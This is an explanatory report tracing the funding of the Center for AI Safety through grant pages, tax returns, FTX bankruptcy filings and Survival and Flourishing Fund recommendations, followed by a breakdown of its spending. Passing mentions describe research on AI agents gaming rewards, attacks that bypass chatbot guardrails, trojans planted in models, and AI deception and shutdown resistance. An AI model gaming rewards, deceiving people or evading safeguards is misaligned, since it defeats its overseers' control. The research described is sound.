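# Who funds the Center for AI Safety

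## What the Center for AI Safety is and how its funding can be traced

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist with a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022 and still directs it. Its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists its work as safety research, building the field of safety researchers, and advocating for safety standards.

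The research ranges from tests of AI systems, such as CheatBench (September 2026), which measures how AI agents game their rewards, to strategy papers such as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Field-building means helping other people work on the subject. CAIS's *Work overview* lists computing resources, funding, teaching materials, workshops and competitions. CAIS is best known for a short 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 700 researchers and public figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

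CAIS depends on donations. Intellispect's *Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc* gives an extract from CAIS's first tax return, which covers the period from its formation in April 2022 to the end of that year. Contributions made up all but $1,560 of its revenue. The return lists none of the contributors, so identifying them means piecing together other people's records.

### Two legal entities

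Two organisations share the name. Center for AI Safety, Inc., called "CAIS" here, is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc. (the CAIS Action Fund) dates from July 2023 and is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4).

The practical difference is lobbying, which in tax law means supporting or opposing particular legislation. A charity may do some lobbying, but not as a substantial part of its work, and it may not take part in election campaigns at all. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose. A charity may also publish policy papers and brief officials. *Help us mitigate AI risks*, the Center for AI Safety's donation page, lists advising governmental bodies among the things a gift pays for. Pressing for legislation is the Action Fund's job, and its 2023 return, again as extracted by Intellispect,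 lists "advocacy and lobbying" first among its programmes.

Tax treatment gives donors one reason to prefer the charity. US donors can deduct gifts to CAIS from their taxable income, while Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists the Action Fund as ineligible for deductible contributions. The Center for AI Policy, a separate 501(c)(4) in the same field, told its own donors that 501(c)(4) status allows it more influence on policy but means they can't deduct their gifts. Donors who mainly want a law passed may accept losing the deduction.

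US law penalises a private foundation that earmarks money for lobbying, and requires it to supervise closely how a non-charity spends a grant. Good Ventures Foundation is behind CAIS's largest publicly listed grants. In its *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023, it reported no lobbying and no transfers to tax-exempt groups outside the charitable category. It also declared a sister body under common control, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is a 501(c)(4).

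Some donors may prefer one programme to the other. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes its aims in terms of American leadership in AI and national security, and lists chip manufacturing first among its priorities. A donor who gives to support technical research may not share those aims.

### Effective altruism

Several of CAIS's early donors came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct their money and careers to where they will do the most good. They compare causes by the size of the problem, how far extra effort could solve it, and how few people already work on it. Many of them also count the interests of people not yet born, which makes even a small chance of human extinction an enormous problem by their criteria. The movement's donors funded AI safety early because of this risk and because the field had very few researchers and very little money from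 governments or traditional foundations. CAIS makes the same appeal on its donation page, where it calls AI safety research "highly neglected".

The Good Ventures tax return fairly represents such a donor's interests. In one year the foundation paid $4,929,000 towards a fund for the movement's own infrastructure, $2,656,024 for treating malnutrition and paediatric emergencies in Chad, $1,250,000 to the Alignment Research Center (an AI safety group) and $162,500 for the welfare of laying hens in Peru. CAIS is on the same list. This mix results from comparing causes, though it would seem odd to someone who knew only AI research.

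### What each public record contains

A funder's grant page is the easiest record to find. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*, on a grant of April 2023, lists the usual details of recipient, month of award, amount and purpose, followed by a three-sentence description. The purpose is "for general support", meaning that CAIS could spend the money on any of its work. The page has no payment date, no conditions and almost no explanation of why the funder chose CAIS. Publication is also voluntary, so a missing page is only weak evidence that a funder made no grant.

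The grants on these pages are described as "recommended", which does not establish that they were paid. For example, Good Ventures describes a grant of $1,433,000, with an award date of February 2023, as support for a philosophy fellowship and for prizes at a 2022 conference. The grant does not appear under CAIS's name among the foundation's payments for the year to June 2023. Another payer, another recipient or a later payment could each explain its absence. The conference was already over by the award date, so an award date can fall after some of the activity a grant funds.

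The same caution applies to the lists of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations, mostly for gifts by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Each row gives the round, the funder, the grantee, the amount, the purpose and the "receiving charity". It records what SFF's process recommended, so proof that money moved has to come from elsewhere. Copies of the list can also introduce errors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund* concerns $1,000,000 from Tallinn in 2024. The wiki's own entry gives the Action Fund as the receiving charity, but the source row printed below it gives CAIS. An automatic check still marked the entry "confirmed" because it compared only the grantee and the amount. It did not compare the receiving charity, which is the field a reader needs to tell whether the money could pay for unlimited lobbying.

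Tax returns are stronger evidence, because officers sign them under penalty of perjury. Most tax-exempt organisations must file one every year. As ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* explains, they must use the full Form 990 unless revenue is under $200,000 and assets are under $500,000, when they can file a shorter form. CAIS's return gives total contributions, spending by category, assets and debts, and the names and pay of directors. It also has a schedule of large donors, but the public copy of a charity's return normally omits their names. Even the confidential version may leave out some donors, because a charity with broad enough public support need list only those who gave more than $5,000 or 2% of its contributions, whichever is greater. If CAIS used that rule for 2022, the threshold was about $133,000.

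A private foundation must list every grant it pays on its return, the Form 990-PF, and its donor schedule is open to the public. Anyone can therefore see that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put $1.91 billion into Good Ventures in the year to June 2023, nearly all of it in shares. Ordinary charities must list their larger grants to other organisations but can keep their own donors' names out of public view.

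Returns also arrive late. According to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, the IRS received CAIS's 2022 return in mid-November 2023.

Court filings exist only where there is a legal dispute, which in CAIS's case concerns FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Lawyers for a bankrupt company work from its bank records, so they can list individual transfers by date and amount, including gifts that no grant page mentioned. Their filings are good evidence that a payment took place but weaker evidence that the recipient owes it back, because the lawyers are arguing for one side.

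CAIS itself provides little further information about who funds it. Its *Privacy Policy* commits it to not sharing donor information with other organisations, which is an ordinary promise for a charity, so the names come mainly from information from the funders.

### Following one grant

The first general-support grant from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making adviser now called Coefficient Giving, is a good test of how the center's funding can be traced, because it left records at every stage.

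Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records a recommended grant of $5,160,000, awarded in November 2022. Good Ventures carries the same text on its site because Open Philanthropy recommends the grants and Good Ventures pays them. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded Good Ventures in 2011, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. An earlier OECD profile adds that the foundation has no full-time staff and distributes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendations.

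The Good Ventures foundation's return confirms the payment, listing $5,160,000 to CAIS for general support under "Paid during the year". That year ran from 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2023. The list has no dates, so Good Ventures paid the money at some point between the award in November 2022 and the end of June 2023. The return is dated 15 May 2024, and Cause IQ listed the grant that July, twenty months after the award.

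The last stage is CAIS's own revenue, where it is uncertain which year includes the grant. CAIS's accounting year ends on 31 December, in the middle of the window for the payment. Even the exact payment date would not settle the year, because under standard US accounting a charity records an unconditional promise as revenue when the donor makes it, and lists the unpaid part as a "grant receivable". It records a conditional promise as revenue only once it has met the condition.

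CAIS reported contributions of $6,658,500 for 2022 and no grants receivable at the end of the year, so every gift in that year's revenue had arrived as cash by then. Its cash balance confirms this. Revenue exceeded spending by $5,843,300. Adding the $100,114 of bills CAIS had not yet paid and subtracting the $47,185 it had paid in advance gives $5,896,229, exactly the cash it held on 31 December.

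If Good Ventures paid in the last weeks of 2022, this one grant made up 77% of CAIS's contributions that year, and all other donors together gave $1,498,500. If the grant instead belongs to CAIS's 2023 revenue, the whole $6.7 million for 2022 came from other donors.

Two clues favour 2023. The first is that CAIS's year-end net assets without donor restrictions were $1,560, exactly the sum of its interest and miscellaneous income, which means CAIS treated every 2022 contribution as restricted by its donor. A general-support grant would not normally be classified that way, though accountants sometimes do so when the donor intends it for a later period. The second is that FTX's bankruptcy estate puts the exchange's 2022 transfers to CAIS well above $1,498,500. If CAIS booked those transfers as they came in, the 2022 total is too small to include Open Philanthropy's grant as well. This is an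 inference from the figures, and neither return states the answer.

The records also label the grant with different years. Open Philanthropy's site lists it under 2022, and the foundation reported it on a form with "2022" printed at the top. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a vendor's page compiled from funders' tax filings, lists it under 2023, when the foundation's fiscal year ended. Anyone who adds up the grant pages for a calendar year and compares the sum with CAIS's return for the same year could be off by $5 million on a total of less than $7 million.

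### Donor-advised funds and other intermediaries

Good Ventures is an unusually open donor, but people who give through a donor-advised fund are harder to identify. A person gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends gifts from the account. The sponsor legally owns the money and makes the grant, so its name goes on the payment and the public tax return. The sponsor may tell the recipient who is behind the gift, or the donor may ask to stay anonymous, but either way the public can't identify the donor from the tax filings.

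Grantable lists three well-known sponsors of donor-advised funds among CAIS's funders: Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave about $2.5 million over two years, and Vanguard Charitable and Daffy, which gave much less. The stated purposes, "Sciences" for Silicon Valley Community Foundation and "for recipient's exempt purpose" for Vanguard, don't identify the original donors. Each yearly figure could be one person's gift or the sum of several. The largest sums may not come from individual donors at all, because a community foundation also chooses some grants itself.

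Other entries also name an intermediary instead of the original source. Grantable's table lists a "subaward" from Georgetown University, which normally means that Georgetown passed on part of a grant it had received from someone else. Cause IQ lists $909,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, so that money probably also came from other people. Grantable's table also draws on tax filings but does not include Founders Pledge.

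## The four Open Philanthropy grants, 2022 to 2023

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to CAIS between November 2022 and October 2023. Together they come to $12,485,288.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Payment in Good Ventures' tax filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support | Yes |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy Fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and competition prizes at NeurIPS 2022 | None found under CAIS's name |
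| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support | Yes |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support, as an exit grant | None found under CAIS's name |

Tax filings confirm that Good Ventures paid the two largest grants, which total $9,185,729, or 74% of the overall sum. The only evidence for the other $3,299,559 is the grant pages. Grantable lists no Good Ventures payment to CAIS for 2024, where the exit grant would most likely appear, but it may not have that year's return. It also lists $1,455,200 from Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2023. This amount is slightly larger than the February award and could include it, but nothing in the entry connects the two.

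### The Philosophy Fellowship and the NeurIPS prizes

The February 2023 grant is the only one of the four that Open Philanthropy tied to particular projects. The main project was the Philosophy Fellowship, which brought academic philosophers to CAIS to work on conceptual problems in AI safety. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered PhD students and postdoctoral researchers $60,000 each, plus student fees and a housing stipend, for January to August 2023. About a dozen philosophers took part, so the $60,000 payments would have cost about $720,000, half of the grant, before housing, fees, visiting speakers or staff.

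CAIS justified hiring philosophers by arguing that AI safety was a young field whose basic concepts were still unclear. Fellows were to find a confused idea in the literature, analyse it, and publish the result so that researchers and policymakers could better judge which risks mattered most. According to the center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, guest speakers included the moral philosophers Peter Railton, Shelly Kagan and Hilary Greaves, as well as Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, who worked on AI at DeepMind.

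The fellows wrote a lot in a short time. Elliott Thornley drafted three theorems on the "shutdown problem" of how to design a capable AI agent that will let people turn it off. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in the journal *AI & Society* that agents built on language models reduce the risk of catastrophe. Goldstein also worked with Peter Park and CAIS contributors on a survey of deception by AI systems. Some of the work questioned the field's assumptions. Another Thornley draft, *There are No Coherence Theorems*, for example, rejects results that AI safety writers often cite to argue that advanced agents will pursue goals consistently.

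CAIS's fellowship page puts the number of these papers at eighteen "thus far", while its newsletter reviewing the year, *AISN #28* (2023), puts it at 21, probably because it includes later work. Both counts mix drafts with journal articles, so they are better evidence of activity than of influence. The fellowship also led to three workshops at philosophy conferences, two books and a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited the issue, which received more than 30 submissions, perhaps the best sign that the programme reached philosophers whom CAIS was not paying.

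Open Philanthropy's page does not name the competitions whose prizes the grant supported, but a likely candidate is the workshop on machine-learning safety at NeurIPS, one of the largest academic conferences on machine learning. The workshop's announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, offered $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers, and half was for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI and engaged with existing arguments about it. The second half gave technical researchers a financial reason to consider a subject that many of them would otherwise have left out of their papers.

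The University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* reports that four Oxford computer scientists won one of the best-paper awards. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and reward, and tested penalties meant to stop the system from causing side effects while still letting it finish its task. CAIS's review of 2023 does not list the adversarial robustness workshop, which concerned AI systems' resistance to inputs designed to make them fail. That workshop may have taken place in 2022.

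### General support and the addition of advocacy

The other three grants were for general support, and the 2023 review describes CAIS's work while it had this funding. In February 2023 CAIS opened a computing cluster that AI safety researchers could use for free, and by November about 200 people had used it for 63 projects. CAIS staff also worked on automated attacks that bypass chatbots' safety guardrails, and on "representation engineering", a way of changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. They wrote a textbook, taught online courses and ran a three-day workshop on law and AI safety.

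On the November 2022 page, Open Philanthropy described CAIS's work as "technical research and field-building". For both the April 2023 grant and the exit grant, it described the work as "research, field-building, and advocacy".

CAIS's account of itself changed in a similar way. In an early version of its *About Us* page, CAIS called itself "a research and field-building nonprofit". Advocacy there meant promoting safety among other machine-learning researchers. In the 2023 review, advocacy is one of three "pillars" and is aimed at governments and the public. Under that heading, CAIS listed its statement on extinction risk, advice to the British government on the AI Safety Summit, and a proposed regulatory framework sent to a US agency.

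The new wording shows that Open Philanthropy knew about the advocacy and recommended funding anyway. It is weaker evidence of when the change happened, because funders can write a grant page well after the award.

### The exit grant

Open Philanthropy recommended its last known grant to CAIS in October 2023, six months after its second general-support grant. It described this as an "exit grant" that would provide "approximately one year of operational support", but gave no reason for ending its funding.

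The exit grant looks small for a year of funding. CAIS's net assets rose from about $5.8 million at the start of 2023 to about $8.5 million at the end. During the year it took in at least $5.5 million, counting only the April grant and the money from Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It must have used up at least $2.8 million, or about $8 million if the November 2022 grant belongs to that year's revenue. The exit grant would have lasted at most eight months at the first rate and less than three at the second.

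"Operational support" may mean only costs such as salaries and rent, and exclude the computing cluster, research prizes and other programme costs. Open Philanthropy may also have considered CAIS's existing funds. CAIS's net assets at the end of 2023 were more than four times the exit grant, so Open Philanthropy was not leaving it close to insolvency.

Open Philanthropy has explained other exits. It gave $150,000 to Future of Research, a group working to improve scientific institutions, after an earlier two-year grant. It wrote that it had spent less time on science policy than it expected and could not properly evaluate the group's work. Open Philanthropy's *Charity Science Health*, about a December 2019 exit grant of $214,425, refers to a decision by the charity evaluator GiveWell to stop its support.

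The CAIS page gives no such explanation, and neither does Open Philanthropy's page for the *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant*, which gave $423,500 for a think tank's work on AI policy. So a missing reason is weak evidence of a quarrel. It may only mean that Open Philanthropy had started writing shorter grant pages.

No known public statement from Open Philanthropy or Hendrycks explains the decision. Several explanations are possible, but there is little evidence for any of them.

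Open Philanthropy may have objected to CAIS's advocacy. CAIS published its statement on extinction risk in May 2023, set up the CAIS Action Fund in July, and received the exit grant in October. The Foundation for American Innovation, which also received an exit grant, worked on policy advocacy too. But two cases don't establish a pattern, and Open Philanthropy could have had other reasons. It might have judged, for example, that CAIS could now raise enough money elsewhere because the statement had made it famous.

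Another guess comes from a wider argument about Open Philanthropy's general funding policy. In later online debates, critics from the effective altruism and rationalist communities argued that it had become reluctant to fund outspoken groups, or groups that worked with the political right. Open Philanthropy staff replied that most outside guesses about its funding decisions were wrong, but acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy. Neither side produced evidence about why CAIS lost its grant.

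In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving some areas because working on so many had "stretched us too thin", and stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff. The CAIS exit came the year before and was not part of this withdrawal, and AI safety as a whole remained one of Open Philanthropy's main areas.

The distance may also have come from CAIS's side. A forum post, *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, complains that Hendrycks has denied to journalists that he is an effective altruist, despite taking millions of dollars from the movement's funders. It cites a Bloomberg interview from June 2024. If Hendrycks wanted to be seen as independent of the movement, he might have been content to lose its largest funder. But the interview took place eight months after the exit grant, and the post does not discuss the exit. The reason for the exit is still not public.

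### The reported $8.5 million grant

Longterm Wiki lists another Open Philanthropy grant to CAIS, for $8.5 million in 2024. If it were real, the October 2023 grant would not have been an exit grant.

No grant page for it has turned up. An August 2025 copy of the page for the November 2022 award links to the other three grants in the table above and to no later one. Grantable lists no payment near that size from any funder in 2024. The figure resembles CAIS's net assets at the end of 2023, so someone may have copied a number from the balance sheet into a list of grants.

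Longterm Wiki has made a similar mistake before. It lists a single general-support grant of $5,460,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2023, which the wiki's own automatic check marked "unverifiable" in May 2026. Open Philanthropy's site shows no such grant, but its February and April 2023 awards add up to $5,458,729, so the entry appears to combine the two and round the total. The same entry gives Open Philanthropy's total for 2022 and 2023 as about $10.6 million, which covers the first three grants but omits the exit grant.

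A later grant is still possible, because Coefficient Giving does not publish every grant it recommends. But the $8.5 million figure should not be counted as part of CAIS's known funding without a better source.

### Coefficient Giving after the exit

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the change reflected its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures. It directed more than $100 million of those donors' money in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 with several weeks of the year left.

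This makes later funding harder to follow, because Good Ventures' tax return now covers less of what Coefficient Giving recommends. Coefficient Giving now also runs funds that pool several donors' money, and it draws up lists of possible grants for individual philanthropists. If one of these donors gave to CAIS on its advice, the payment could appear under that donor's name or under no public name. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the absence of new Good Ventures grants does not rule it out.

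Coefficient Giving kept funding AI safety after it stopped funding CAIS. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide to the field's donors, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, across 226 listed grants, and expects it to give about $1 billion in 2026. The next largest funder in the guide, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million in 2025. These figures are rough, partly because some grants are unpublished. The four CAIS grants together equal about 3% of Coefficient Giving's estimated total for 2025.

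Some of the money goes to groups that do the kind of technical research CAIS does. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The grant is nearly three times the total Open Philanthropy recommended for CAIS.

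## FTX, Jaan Tallinn and the other donors

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, was a large donor to CAIS before Open Philanthropy made its first award. FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects the failed company's assets for its creditors, told a court that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS between May and September 2022. The payments began within weeks of CAIS's formation and nearly equal the $6,658,500 in contributions that CAIS reported for the whole year.

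Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist who gave heavily to AI safety and pandemic prevention. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers. FTX's creditors then had a reason to want its charitable gifts back.

### The clawback claim

US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover, or "claw back," some of the payments a company made before it failed. Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, which includes all the payments to CAIS. The estate can recover a payment by showing either that the company meant to defraud its creditors or that it was insolvent and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. Gifts are vulnerable to the second argument because the donor gets nothing back that creditors could sell. The estate doesn't have to show in either case that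 the charity knew about the fraud.

A charity has several possible defences, but most of them are weak when the donor is a company:

- **Good faith.** An innocent recipient can keep the money to the extent that it gave something of value in exchange. This helps a contractor who did paid work more than a charity that received a gift.
- **The exception for charitable gifts.** In 1998 Congress protected ordinary donations, such as a churchgoer's weekly offering, from the insolvency argument. The exception covers only gifts by a "natural person", so it would help CAIS only if some of the money came from Bankman-Fried or a colleague personally. It gives no protection if the donor intended to cheat creditors.
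- **Solvency.** CAIS could argue that FTX was still solvent on the date of a particular transfer, though FTX's missing customer deposits would make that hard to prove.
- **Time.** The estate generally had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, so its deadline fell in November 2024.

Having already spent the money is not a defence, but it affects how much the estate can expect to collect and therefore what it might accept in a settlement.

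On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to subpoena CAIS under Bankruptcy Rule 2004, which lets an estate question outsiders about a failed company's property before deciding whether to sue them. The estate said it had first asked CAIS to account for the money voluntarily, and that CAIS had refused. If so, its lawyers may simply have advised it not to hand over records without a court order.

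No settlement, repayment or order on the motion has turned up in public court records. The deadline for suing has passed, but the two sides could have agreed to extend it or settled privately. Full repayment was realistic for charities in this position, since Effective Ventures, which housed several of the effective altruism movement's main organisations, agreed in late 2023 to return about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. There is no evidence that CAIS reached a similar agreement.

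### How Jaan Tallinn's money is allocated

Jaan Tallinn, who has also served on CAIS's board, has been a steadier donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has listed recommended gifts from him to CAIS in every year since 2023. Most of them came out of the S-Process, short for "simulation process", which works roughly like this:

1. An organisation applies. To be sure of consideration, it needs a "speculation grant", a quick payment approved by one of SFF's advisers, whom it calls speculators. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.
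2. A panel of evaluators, called recommenders, studies the applications. Each recommender estimates how much good every extra dollar would do for each applicant. The first dollar is usually worth the most, and at some point more money stops being useful.
3. Software turns these estimates into a table of grants. It takes the recommenders in turn and spends part of each one's share on whichever applicant that person values most at the margin.
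4. The recommenders vote on which applicants to discuss, argue about them, and revise their estimates until the last meeting.
5. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders themselves, which determine how much of his money each of them directs. He can then adjust the final amounts, and he remains free to make grants that the process did not endorse.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that its system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. If one recommender thought CAIS was the best use of the first $200,000 and the other five would give it nothing, CAIS could still receive $200,000, as long as that recommender directed enough money. A recommendation is therefore weak evidence of what the panel as a whole thought of CAIS.

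The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also has an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* introduced the committee in 2024, and the committee made three of the grants below.

### What SFF recommended

| Round | CAIS | CAIS Action Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first half | $22,000 | None listed |
| 2023, second half | $909,000 | $420,000 |
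| 2024, Initiative Committee | $1,000,000 and $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2024, S-Process | $1,146,000 | $1,621,000 |
| 2025 | $289,000 | $772,000 |
| 2026 | $135,000, plus a $357,000 matching pledge | None listed |
| Total, including the pledge | $4,158,000 | $3,813,000 |

The total for both organisations is about $7.97 million. All the grants were for general support except the Initiative Committee's $300,000, which went to the charity for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of advanced AI chips. Longterm Wiki has a conflicting entry for the Initiative Committee's $1,000,000 grant, but according to SFF's list the Action Fund was the receiving charity, so the money could pay for lobbying.

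Nearly two-thirds of the total dates from 2024. Combined recommendations for the two organisations rose from $1.35 million in 2023 to $5.07 million in 2024, then fell to $1.06 million in 2025 and $492,000 in 2026.

The peak came in the year after Open Philanthropy's exit grant, so Tallinn may have been replacing part of the lost money. SFF recommended $2,446,000 for CAIS itself in 2024, about a third of the $7.3 million that Open Philanthropy had recommended in 2023. More than half of SFF's 2024 money was for the Action Fund, which received none of the four Open Philanthropy grants.

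The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total recommendations rose from $19.01 million (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024) to $34.33 million (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025), so the fall in 2025 did not happen because Tallinn was giving less overall. The combined share going to CAIS and the Action Fund fell from about 15% to 3%.

A change of evaluators may explain some of this. In 2024 the six recommenders on SFF's main panel were responsible for 92% of the S-Process money for the two organisations. The three named members were the writer Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan. None of them was among the four people named on the 2025 main panel, although both panels also had anonymous members. SFF warns applicants that each round has new recommenders, who may see their work differently. The 2025 recommenders may also have thought that CAIS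 had become less effective or needed less money, but SFF did not publish their reasons.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also suggested that other donors give CAIS another $90,000 or $290,000, depending on how much extra money was available. These suggested amounts do not belong in a total of Tallinn's gifts.

### Why recommendations and payments differ

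SFF's list does not reliably show what Tallinn paid. In the 2025 round, the final recommendation for CAIS was $289,000, but CAIS had already been awarded a speculation grant of $433,911.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund counts an earlier speculation grant towards its final recommendation, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. An organisation receives the difference if its speculation grant was smaller than the recommendation, and keeps the grant but gets nothing more if it was larger. CAIS should therefore have received $433,911 in total, about 50% more than the figure on the main list. The Action Fund's speculation grant that year was $285,000, so the organisation was due another $487,000 to reach its recommended $772,000.

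The speculation grant to CAIS was the third largest in the 2025 announcement and slightly more than a typical speculator's budget of $400,000. At least one speculator evidently thought more highly of CAIS than the later panel did. SFF gives speculators a reason to predict the panel's views correctly by enlarging their budgets when the panel values their grants highly.

The same thing happened to the Action Fund in the second half of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $420,000, but it also reported a $600,000 speculation grant that replaced this amount. Correcting both entries raises the intended total for CAIS and the Action Fund from $7.97 million to about $8.3 million.

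Even the corrected figures are for intended grants, and SFF cautions that Tallinn may not complete a recommended grant if the logistics are too difficult. Cause IQ probably records the payment of one of the larger grants, though. It lists $909,000 from Founders Pledge, exactly the amount that SFF recommended for CAIS in the second half of 2023. SFF has also used Founders Pledge as the receiving charity for another organisation, so Tallinn's grant to CAIS could have been paid the same way. If the two entries are the same gift, Tallinn did pay it, and adding Founders Pledge's money to his would count it twice.

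### The 2026 round

Almost three-quarters of SFF's 2026 recommendation for CAIS is a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if CAIS raises money from other donors. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025 to make organisations less dependent on a single funder. Applicants who agree to take some of their money as a matching pledge get a boost in the evaluation.

Under the 2025 rules, each organisation chose its own matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 for every outside dollar. To collect the full $357,000, CAIS would have to raise $1,428,000 at the lowest rate or $89,250 at the highest. The rate CAIS chose is not known, and neither is how much of the pledge it has collected. The other $135,000 does not depend on outside donations.

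Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid Open Philanthropy's largest grants to CAIS, was also a major funder of SFF in 2026. He is listed alongside Tallinn in about 70 of that year's roughly 115 entries, but the CAIS entry names only Tallinn. Tallinn is also the only funder named for several other well-known groups, including METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The list doesn't include reasons for these decisions, so it isn't evidence of what Moskovitz thinks of CAIS.

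### Smaller and corporate donors

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, has probably given CAIS two small grants. The clearer case is from a 2024 Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round for research on computer chips that could help enforce agreements about AI. *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) recommended $22,000 for CAIS, with $21,000 from the institute and $1,000 from the biotechnology entrepreneur Blake Borgeson. This was the smallest of the round's nine recommendations. Tallinn funded other projects in the round but gave CAIS nothing.

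The other case is the $22,000 from the first half of 2023, which SFF's list credits to Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute also funded that round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) does not show which funder paid for each grant. But in July 2023 the institute published its own page for a $22,000 grant to CAIS. Its *2023 Grants* also describes eight other projects that received recommendations in the same round, all of which SFF's list credits to Tallinn. Most likely, the institute paid the $22,000 and SFF's list names the wrong funder. If so, Tallinn's total is $22,000 too high.

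Donor-advised funds are a larger source of uncertainty. Some of the roughly $2.5 million from Silicon Valley Community Foundation could be Tallinn's, because SFF pays most speculation grants from a donor-advised fund that he finances. Adding every fund sponsor's payments to the grants SFF recommended could therefore count some gifts twice.

Outside organisations have also supported particular CAIS projects. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, backed SafeBench, a CAIS competition that offered $250,000 in prizes for new ways to measure AI risks. Scale AI, the data company co-founded by Alexandr Wang, worked with CAIS on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions for AI systems. Question writers competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

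Adding these prize pools to CAIS's income would be a mistake, because a partner can pay prizewinners directly, or contribute staff and computing time, without giving CAIS any money.

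## The accounts and who governs the organisation

CAIS reported about $33 million in revenue and $16 million in spending between its formation in April 2022 and the end of 2024. Its Form 990s give these totals:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6,660,060 | $816,760 | $5,843,300 | $5,843,300 |
| 2023 | $16,089,191 | $8,134,449 | $7,954,742 | $8,538,240 |
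| 2024 | $10,235,085 | $7,163,607 | $3,071,478 | $11,609,718 |

The 2024 return is the latest in public nonprofit databases. With the usual six-month extension, CAIS had until mid-November 2026 to file for 2025, so that return may take a while to appear.

At the end of 2024, CAIS had enough money to cover about 19 months of spending at that year's rate, up from about 13 months a year earlier. The money would probably not last that long, because donors may have restricted how some of it can be used and CAIS has since hired more senior staff.

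At CAIS's actual rate of spending in 2023, the exit grant from Open Philanthropy would have lasted less than three months.

### What the money paid for

CAIS spent 12% of its revenue in 2022, when it had five employees. According to Cause IQ, its main activities were the NeurIPS workshop, which drew more than 140 papers, the launch of the Philosophy Fellowship, and a competition to detect "trojans", hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in an AI model. Seventy teams submitted more than 1,200 entries to the competition.

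Spending rose tenfold in 2023. The computing cluster cost $2.8 million, according to the return's programme figures on Impala, a database for fundraisers. The cluster had 256 Nvidia A100 chips and its own support staff. That year it supported 63 projects, at an average cost of about $44,000 each, and 36 papers published or submitted for review.

CAIS also surveyed the cluster's users, and 70% said their projects would not have been possible at the same scale without it. The other 30% said it had sped up their projects significantly. People who get free computing have a reason to praise it, so the papers are better evidence that the cluster was useful.

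Field-building cost another $1.2 million. CAIS trained 291 students in its technical course, brought 25 legal scholars and policy researchers into a new group on AI safety and law, and met more than 1,000 machine-learning researchers at conference events. Field-building and the cluster together made up about half of the year's spending. The rest covered CAIS's other expenses, including its own research and administration.

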